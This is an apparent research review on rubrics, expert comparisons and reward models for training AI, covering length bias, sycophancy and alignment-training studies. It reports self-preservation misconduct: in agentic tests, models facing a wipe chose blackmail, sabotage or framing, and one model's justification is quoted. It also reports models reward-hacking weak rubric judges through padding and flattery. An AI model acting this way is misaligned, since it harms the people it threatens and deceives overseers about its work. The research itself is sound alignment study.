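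The equations assume that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting changed only the length. The second assumption is doubtful, because the extra words probably affected quality too. The 66% figure overstates the effect of length if the model added useful analysis, and understates it if the model added padding that made the document worse.

On these figures, the lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57% of the time if the two were equally long. The majority of seventeen independent picks at that rate would put the levels in the right order about 72% of the time instead of 92%. Rubric judgments matched the order 54.2% of the time, although length may have affected those too. Comparisons could therefore lose much of their advantage when documents are equally long.

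Working quickly may have encouraged the lawyers to rely on length. The median comparison took under two minutes, which leaves little time to read two legal documents closely. The slower half of comparisons matched the intended order 70.8% of the time, and the faster half matched it 64.9% of the time.

### Whether length is a bias or part of quality

A good memo may need to be long to cover exceptions, competing readings of a clause and practical advice, and a lawyer who prefers it for that coverage isn't making a mistake. The lawyers also responded to word count less mechanically than a simple bias would suggest. Their picks matched the intended order 64% of the time when the gap in word count was smallest and 66% when it was largest, at roughly 1,000 to 3,000 words.

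Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it more correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct answers to school problems from about 170 words to nearly 480 and had five reward models score them alongside incorrect answers. The oldest model barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers at ordinary lengths, but it strongly favoured the correct ones once they were padded. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove the preference for long answers, and those models tended to score short incorrect answers above padded correct ones.

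Removing the effect of length altogether can also discard something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods of separating length from reward lowered accuracy at predicting people's preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. Graders who use criteria don't always reward length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), models that graded with a rubric gave long answer sheets no advantage, and short ones received scores across the whole range.

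When a developer asks lawyers how much they care about length, the wording of the question seems to matter. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI with what they reward in its answers. The relative importance people gave to general priorities added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length. But people who had more often asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. A developer may therefore learn more from a lawyer's complaint that page three repeats page two than from a statement that concision matters.

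### Length and flattery in reward models

*JudgmentBench* shows how well each method recovers an intended ranking. It trained no model, so it does not show whether a model trained on the lawyers' picks would write better memos or only longer ones. Other research shows that reward models learn superficial cues from people's choices.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. On average, the exaggerated features had a weak negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with a reward model's (0.36). The researchers traced part of this mismatch to the training data. People had slightly favored jargon there, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time when the other did not, but on the jargon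 test the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Flattery is a more serious case than length because few people would defend it as a reason for preferring an answer. Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with users *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. People rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more, even though these answers made them less willing to act for other people's benefit. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn to reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. When labellers tend to prefer the answer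 that agrees, the learned reward favours agreement too, and further training can amplify this bias.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where a model normally gave the right answer the highest score. When they added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, all five models sometimes favored the suggested answer, at rates between 24% and 63%. A simple correction that worked for length bias failed here because it also made the models less likely to favor a user's suggestion when it was right.

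Experts who judge documents written for someone else may be less exposed to flattery. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge answers to opinions that weren't their own, the participants preferred the sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges preferred it 75% to 85% of the time. This suggests that flattery is less likely to sway a lawyer grading a memo for an imaginary client than a user rating advice about their own quarrel, or a model standing in for the lawyer. But *JudgmentBench* can't test this, because its legal memos didn't flatter anyone.

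### What a rubric lets people check

The strongest reason to keep rubrics is that people can inspect and dispute them. Nagl discusses law exams in Germany, where the law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. A student who loses four points for missing a defence can point to the paragraph that discusses it, but one whose exam lost a comparison has nothing specific to contest, and might have won against a different exam. Nagl concludes that comparisons, as graders now use them, suit leaderboards better than exams.

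Rubrics can also predict an expert's judgment well when that expert wrote them. Nagl describes a study of 205 student answers from four American law finals. GPT-5's grades correlated 0.66 to 0.80 with the professor's without a rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own rubric. Comparing answers in pairs with that rubric did no better. The answers varied naturally, and the standard was the professor's actual grade. The poor results in *JudgmentBench* may therefore reflect its particular rubrics and documents more than rubrics in general.

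A rubric can still miss what matters most. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a model graded three draft judgments using an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Because the criteria are written down, someone can at least find the gap and add a rule about fatal errors.

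Developers can inspect choices in a similar way by describing them in terms of written criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria and estimated weights for 89 of them from language models' rankings of answers. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but when Google's Gemma 3 used it as a guide to rank answers, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive. The researchers could see this weight and so could replace it with a penalty before training. The method gives no direct control over behaviour that the criteria omit.

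*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the choices instead. Its method finds features that distinguish the answers in a dataset and describes them in words, so no one has to guess beforehand which ones matter. A developer could apply it to the lawyers' picks to look for cues besides length that nobody had thought to test.

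## Training models on rubrics, written in advance or derived from choices

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* used rubrics only for grading. Flaws in a rubric matter more in training, because the model keeps changing its answers in whatever way earns more points. Other researchers have trained models on rubrics, mostly in medicine and science. Some have also started from recorded choices and looked for written principles that could explain them.

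### One round of training

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

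A larger model, GPT-4o, turned the reference answer into seven criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. Suppose two answers are scored against these criteria. Answer A lists the patient's blood values, works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why a bigger first dose is risky, but shows no calculation.

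| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | no | no |
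| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |

Answer A earns 2.4 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.45. Answer B earns 2.6, a reward of 0.49. In each round of training, the model writes 16 answers to a question and a separate judge model scores them. The training algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the average is 0.40, the model will learn to write more answers like both A and B, including the one that recommends about five times the safe dose.

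A small change in the weights can even put the dangerous answer first. Gunjal and colleagues also list points for this rubric, 2 to 5 for each good feature and minus 1 for the pitfall. With those points, Answer A wins 10 to 9. The soybean system had the same weakness, since a plant could lack an essential sign and make up the score elsewhere. A physician would say that correct arithmetic can't make up for an overdose, but a weighted sum allows this unless the safe dose outweighs everything else or is required for getting any points.

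*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of 30 criteria, a threshold the researchers calibrated with physicians. An answer could still pass without meeting the criteria that matter most.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for a single mark out of 10. A judge working this way can treat an overdose as disqualifying, but nobody can see how much weight it gave each criterion.

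### Rubrics against other rewards

The researchers tested their medical models on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, each with scoring criteria that physicians wrote. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
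| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own. The better ones still carried physicians' knowledge to the trained model, because another model wrote them from reference answers that clinicians had approved. Model-written rubrics produced without those answers scored four points lower and barely beat marking against a reference.

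Training models to imitate experts' answers gave the worst result. One likely reason is that a model trained this way learns an answer's phrasing as well as its substance, while a model trained on a rubric is rewarded for any answer with the right content.

In the main experiment, training on rubrics beat training on the judge's bare mark by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. That test probably favours rubrics, since it marks answers in much the same way as the training did. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions that needs no rubric, the gain was up to 7%, which is smaller but harder to attribute to a match between training and test.

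Exact weights mattered little, as we would expect from Dawes's work on random weights. In a separate test, rubrics without importance labels gave a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for rubrics with them. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfalls because foreseeing how an answer will go wrong takes human experience.

All the rival rewards in this study came from an AI judge, so it can't show whether stated criteria work better than people's choices. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that question in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations. For each request, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a large model listed the ways an answer could fail. Each item became a yes-or-no question, such as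 whether the text is in Spanish.

A judge used the checklists to score pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. For comparison, they repeated the training but used two well-known reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to pick the better answer.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (lenient marking) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
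| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Each kind of reward did best on the tests that most resembled it. Checklists did best on the first three tests, which check whether an answer meets specific requirements. Skywork did best on the last two, in which an AI judge picks the better of two answers to an ordinary request.

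Skywork also predicted preferences much better than checklists did. On the hard chat questions of a standard test for reward models, it chose the preferred answer 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for checklists. On safety questions, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. Yet training with Skywork made the model worse at meeting constraints, so a developer who picks the reward that best predicts experts' choices may end up with a worse model.

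Checklists that a model wrote after seeing flawed answers led to better results on two of the three instruction tests than checklists it wrote from the request alone. Surgeons likewise gave fuller accounts when an interviewer asked about particular decisions than when they described an operation from memory. But no expert wrote or reviewed the checklists, so the study is better evidence about explicit criteria in general than about what experts can state.

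### Applying a criterion takes judgment

Experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades answers against them. A criterion can add points or, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes, subtract them.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians had judged the same answer on the same criterion, and in 22.5% of cases the verdicts differed. That may sound low, but the physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said it that often at random would disagree with probability

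$$2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35\%$$

The physicians therefore disagreed nearly two-thirds as often as they would have by guessing. The comparison is rough because up to five physicians judged some cases, which makes a split more likely. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own figures, in which physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time and the grading model agreed with physicians at rates in the same range. The model can therefore serve as one more physician grader, but its grades don't establish who is right when graders disagree.

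Removing unusually strict physicians wouldn't reduce disagreement much, because differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained another 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. When a conversation left out relevant information, the odds of disagreement more than doubled, perhaps because physicians filled the gap in different ways. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. A developer could reduce some of the disagreement by adding the missing details, though they account for only about 3% of the variation.

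The analysis covers 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians probably agree more about whether an answer meets a specific criterion, such as recommending 150 mEq. The study didn't test whether they agree on which criteria a rubric should contain, and they may agree less about that.

### How models exploit rubrics

A model in training can raise its score by giving better answers or by giving answers that the judge overrates. Researchers call the second *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured it by training a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies checked the judge's scores but did not influence training.

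Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the model's judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its judge's marks kept rising.

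The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required content, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might accept "give bicarbonate cautiously" as a recommendation of 150 mEq. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions across the three groups. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should prevent some of these mistakes.

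*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, padding and self-praise as other tricks that models use. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

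Developers can watch for exploitation by using a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes using a stronger one from a different family of models every 20 training steps. This costs money, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. Once it stops shrinking, further gains in reward are suspect. In all four of their main training runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the outside judges' scores peaked.

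A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the model's answers from before and after the medical training that used the strong judge. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

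One plausible cause is that about 90% of the points in these model-written rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 28% to 43% for those that rewarded including content, but fell from 52% to 50% for the rest. Answers also grew longer and made more false claims.

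Physicians appear to think of faults more often than models do. In HealthBench, criteria about correctness or things to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight. Such criteria can also be very informative. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models' scores in two other medical tests.

No physician compared the answers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, so the checkers may have misjudged which model was better. The researchers also ran each training set-up only once. But a liking for short answers is unlikely to fully explain the checkers' preference, because they also rated the trained model as less accurate. So overall judgments don't always favor longer answers, although those of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to.

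### Adding criteria as the model changes

An expert who writes a rubric before training has to guess what the model will do wrong. MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues argued in 2025 that a fixed rubric can miss failures that only appear as the model changes. They proposed using pairwise comparisons of answers to identify new criteria during training.

Suppose the medical model starts to end every answer with a paragraph of standard warnings. The original rubric may reward the warnings or ignore them. Someone choosing between a padded answer and a plain one can see the problem and add a criterion against it, which the judge can then apply to thousands of later answers.

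Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric can create feedback loops, since the model's answers influence the criteria, which then influence the model. If another model makes the comparisons, the criteria could drift from what any expert wants. A physician could review each new criterion before it takes effect, which would take far less time than marking all the answers.

### Turning recorded choices into principles

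Developers often have choices without any reasons attached. Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced *Inverse Constitutional AI* to recover principles from them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested a version that works as follows:

1. A model sees pairs of answers along with the choice a person made, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The researchers collected 400 candidates from each dataset.
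2. A program groups principles with similar meanings and reduces the list to 100.
3. A model applies each principle to each pair. It votes for one of the answers or says that the principle doesn't apply.
4. A program picks 30 principles one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves how well a majority vote reproduces the recorded choices.
5. A model reads the 30 principles and predicts choices that played no part in the earlier steps.

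The researchers tried this with six models on three public collections of preferences between AI answers. The predictions were right 64.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest achievable score is unknown, but it must be well below 100% if people's choices are unstable. None of the collections records the choices of a single profession, so experts' choices might be easier or harder to reconstruct.

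Some of the principles are too narrow to be useful, such as one that favours an answer for not mentioning "previous recipe failures". Two models also derived different principles from the same collection. Many of one model's principles concerned relationships and understanding the user's worries, while the other's included practical advice on cash flow and cleaning. Each set predicted about 66% of new choices, so a developer can't tell from the predictions which is closer to people's reasons. This is a small practical example of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

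Clifford and colleagues mention the method of Movva and colleagues as an alternative to asking a model to guess why someone made a particular choice. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text down into a limited number of recurring features. But a feature that predicts choices may not be the reason for them.

### When principles conflict

Even a perfect list of principles wouldn't determine a decision, because principles can conflict. For example, one of the constitutions that Clifford and colleagues recovered favours both answers that are "more descriptive and elaborate" and answers with "clearer and more direct language".

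Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Answer A tells her in two sentences to ask a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. Answer B gives the same advice, then adds a page on how the drugs interact and a bulleted list of other painkillers. The first principle favours B and the second favours A.

If each principle counts as one vote, the result is a tie, and the researchers' program breaks ties by picking whichever answer comes first. The program could instead follow the principle with the better record on past choices. If elaborate answers won 66% of the time and direct ones 62%, it would pick B. The constitution also favours answers in list format, and counting that principle gives B a two-to-one majority. A language model that reads all the principles might still pick A because a worried patient needs a quick answer.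 All these decisions are consistent with the written principles.

The people whose choices produced the list may have had a clear priority, but the list doesn't record it. For example, a physician might want short answers for patients and long ones for colleagues. The list also gives extra weight to any principle that appears twice in slightly different words.

Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to a language model and to a program that counted votes. The language model predicted 64.5% of people's choices correctly, and the vote-counting program predicted 60.7%. The two gave the same answer only 73.4% of the time. With accuracies that close, they could have agreed in up to 96% of cases, so methods with similar accuracy can still decide many cases differently.

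Changing the model that applies the principles had a similar effect. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they voted for the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a single model asked twice. A developer who applies the same expert principles with a different model may therefore get different decisions.

The researchers then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others using counterexamples. The new versions often include exceptions, as in a preference for complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Agreement between the language model and the vote rose to 78.4%, and the two became almost equally accurate. But someone still has to decide how much detail is excessive. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging unstable cases for people to examine. If the principles came from physicians' choices, the developer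 could show these cases to the same physicians and ask which principle should take priority, and when.

### Weights that people can see and change

Numerical weights can also settle conflicts. If directness has a weight of 0.7 and elaboration 0.5, Answer A wins by 0.2, and anyone who disagrees can propose different numbers. Gaebler and colleagues used models' rankings of answers to estimate weights for the criteria they had drawn from Claude's constitution.

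The estimated weights depended on the model, although all three models were given the same constitution. The weight on sycophancy was positive in Gemma's rankings, near zero in Qwen's and negative in GPT-OSS's.

Sycophancy is also hard to detect in a single answer, because agreement with a user may be sincere. The researchers therefore had the grader compare each answer with answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. If the praise for a poem disappears when the user doesn't say they like it, the original answer was probably flattery.

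Gaebler and colleagues trained models with adjusted weights by scoring a fixed set of candidate answers and having each model imitate the best one for each request. They then asked the models to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. A stronger penalty on sycophancy narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments.

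Other weights involved a trade-off. When the researchers increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also complied more often with harmful requests. A developer can use the weights to set the balance between helpfulness and safety, but still needs a reason to choose one balance over another.

A fixed set of criteria can also keep some biases out of a trained model. The researchers altered preference data to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, which also spread to their film recommendations. Models trained with rewards based on the criteria picked up much less of it. One criterion covered treating men and women differently, but none could record which sex benefited, so the rewards could capture little of the stereotype.

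That protection has a drawback when the choices come from experts. If a physician's choices reflect a sound consideration that nobody put in the rubric, a reward limited to the rubric's criteria will mostly leave it out, just as it left out the stereotype. A developer could look for such omissions by training an ordinary reward model on the same choices and showing the physician the cases where the two rank the options differently.

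This method would need two further tests before anyone relied on it for a profession. The first is to estimate the weights from experts' choices, since the rankings behind the current weights came from AI models. The second is to train with reinforcement learning. The researchers selected from existing answers, which gave the trained model little opportunity to search for ways to fool the grader. Reinforcement learning would give it that opportunity, as it did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

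## Training Claude on reasons and on good behaviour alone

Developers can also include reasons in a model's training text, instead of using them only to score its answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training Claude on examples of good behaviour with training it on examples that also explained the behaviour at more length. They wanted Claude to act well in situations unlike its training, so their experiments bear on transfer more directly than most of the evidence so far.

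### A test that tempts the model

In each test, Claude acts as an AI agent with a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it. In one story, its instructions make serving American interests its primary goal. It reads company emails and learns that the new leadership has approved wiping it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Claude could threaten to expose him. In other stories, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The people and companies are fictional.

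Models that chose blackmail often argued for it first. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then concluded that the stakes justified it because a decommissioned model could no longer serve American interests.

Kutasov and colleagues blame the misconduct on gaps in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training was chat, and none of it showed Claude using tools such as email to carry out a task. They think Claude fell back in these unfamiliar situations on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. One piece of evidence is that in a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have been partly tied to the character called Claude, although misconduct was still fairly common under that name.

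### Good behaviour with more or less reasoning

The researchers first tried training on situations much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of stories about such situations and responded to them. Another model removed the responses in which Claude gave in to temptation, leaving about 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them lowered its average misconduct across the three kinds of test from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given how similar the examples were to the test.

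Using Anthropic's RLHF preference model to choose the examples worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good conduct in these situations. A reward model that works well for chat may therefore be unreliable for evaluating an agent's actions.

The researchers then gave Claude additional instructions and had it respond again. The best version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and oppose deception. It also told Claude to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics and values, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples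 in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

| Examples that Claude Sonnet 4 imitated | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in stories like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
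| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Advice to people in dilemmas

The last dataset in the table is very different from the test. The user has the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice.

In one example, staff at a power grid must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. Attackers now move faster than staff can approve a response, so a security specialist asks Claude whether to let software act alone up to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number. It says the answer depends on details of the grid that it doesn't have, and that operations staff, executives and possibly regulators should be involved. It asks why an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests letting software take small, reversible measures immediately while people approve anything that could seriously disrupt service.

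Claude produced these conversations itself. It drew principles from its constitution and invented situations that would test each one. It drafted the user's message, then revised it to sound more like a person had written it. It was then instructed to follow the constitution when answering the message. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

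The final rewriting accounted for most of the reduction in misconduct. Without it, the misconduct rate after training was 19%, barely below the 22% for the model without this training. Skipping the revision of the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

Training on the advice matched the effect of training on a dataset 28 times its size, and did better on an automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on stories like the test barely improved the audit results, though it lowered misconduct on the test enough that a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem nearly solved.

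Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on stories like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those stories. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

Training Claude to give advice on other people's dilemmas changed how it acted when it faced dilemmas itself. This is surprising because the training examples contained no actions. By contrast, the magistrates Dhami studied named the right factors on a questionnaire but seemed to decide cases differently.

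### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. Their results support using richer examples but don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

The examples in the weaker dataset also contained reasons, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more reasoning. In one example, Claude is about to compete with a rival AI for control of boat repairs, and staff suggest sabotaging the rival. In the response written without the additional instructions, Claude refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks.

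The additional instructions could also have changed what Claude did in the examples. In a sample written with them, Claude faces an unfair performance measure and has a chance to falsify records. It decides to finish its urgent work, document the situation, explain why the measure is flawed and raise the matter through proper channels. A model that imitates this response learns an acceptable way to object as well as a reason not to cheat, and having that way to object may be what keeps it from blackmailing someone.

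Rewriting the advice may likewise have given the answers better judgment, a calmer tone and more respect for human oversight, along with better reasons. The original answers probably gave plenty of reasons, since advice about a dilemma normally does, yet training on them had little effect. So giving reasons isn't enough. Either the reasons have to be good ones, or some other improvement mattered.

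Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on well-behaved responses was more effective when the responses were still preceded by an instruction telling Claude to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This may be because the model learned to behave well even when told to be ruthless. The effect doesn't depend on adding reasons to the responses.

A cleaner experiment would delete only the ethical reasoning from the examples that brought misconduct down to 3%. A second version could replace the reasoning with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If both versions worked about as poorly as the original examples of good behaviour, the reasons would be the likely cause of the improvement. If misconduct stayed near 3%, the likely cause would be the actions.

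The reasons in a demonstration are also behaviour that a model learns to imitate. The researchers had turned off Claude's separate thinking stage, so its reasoning was part of the response, and training taught it to write similar passages. When the trained model read Kyle's emails, it listed five options, called blackmail manipulative and decided to accept the wipe. Writing that blackmail is a betrayal of basic ethics may itself make a model less likely to write a threat in the next paragraph. Researchers could test this by making the trained model choose an action before it writes anything else.

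The reasons also did not come from experts. Anthropic wrote the constitution, and Claude wrote the examples using the constitution as a guide. Nobody asked power-grid engineers how they would handle the approval limit or whether they accepted Claude's advice. An engineer might think that refusing to name a number is unhelpful to someone whose network is under attack.

The study suggests that a written standard can improve demonstrations when a capable model applies it to each one. It did not test whether the reasons experts report would have the same effect. Surgeons may leave important decisions out of their explanations, and doctors may overrate some cues in theirs. Claude could compare every answer with the written standard and revise it, which people explaining their own past decisions usually can't do. A developer could test experts' reasons by training separate models on the same doctors'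 decisions, one with the doctors' own explanations, one with a model's explanations and one with none.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also taught Claude its constitution directly. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents that discussed the constitution, sometimes critically, or portrayed an AI that followed it. The researchers trained a model on these documents before teaching it to chat, so it learned about the constitution much as it had learned about everything else.

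Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Training on a collection with more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% in the earlier experiments, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with much less safety training.

Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail. They described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled criticism or stayed calm, so the researchers could include reasons for its conduct that would be awkward to state in a chat. Adding about 12,000 such stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

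A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. To check, the researchers compared how well models remembered the constitution with how they answered open-ended questions and how often they blackmailed. Models that remembered it better also behaved better. This is encouraging, but training on more documents would probably improve all these measures, even if remembering the text had no effect on behaviour.

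The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe the character it is meant to have without fully adopting it, so its explanation of Claude's values doesn't show that it holds them.

Later training can undo the effects of earlier training, so the researchers also tested whether the benefits lasted. They trained one version of a small Claude model only on general examples. They trained three others first on the constitution documents, then on general examples, examples of harmless conduct or conversations about the model's values. They then used reinforcement learning to train all four to avoid harm. The benefits of the documents persisted, and the combination produced a better model than either kind of training alone.

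This reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct the constitution recommends, so it didn't test whether the model would keep what it had learned if training rewarded the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

They also found that more varied training data helps, even without added reasons. They took ordinary training conversations about harmful requests and kept the users' requests the same, but made the background instructions more varied and added descriptions of tools that Claude didn't need. Misconduct on the blackmail and sabotage tests then fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit of the advice and documents may also come from showing Claude a wider range of situations.

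### A similar experiment at OpenAI

OpenAI had less success with stories. Its March 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, a second trained on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, and a third trained on neither. The documents included stories, news articles and lectures, and explained why each AI had rejected the alternative. All three copies then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

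As expected, the copy that had read about good AIs did best on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, and the copy that had read about bad AIs did worst. In realistic conversations, these two usually did equally well, and at least as well as the copy that had read neither. When the models worked as agents, all three did about equally well on average.

One exception fits Anthropic's results. In the blackmail test, the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about badly behaved ones. The order was reversed on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

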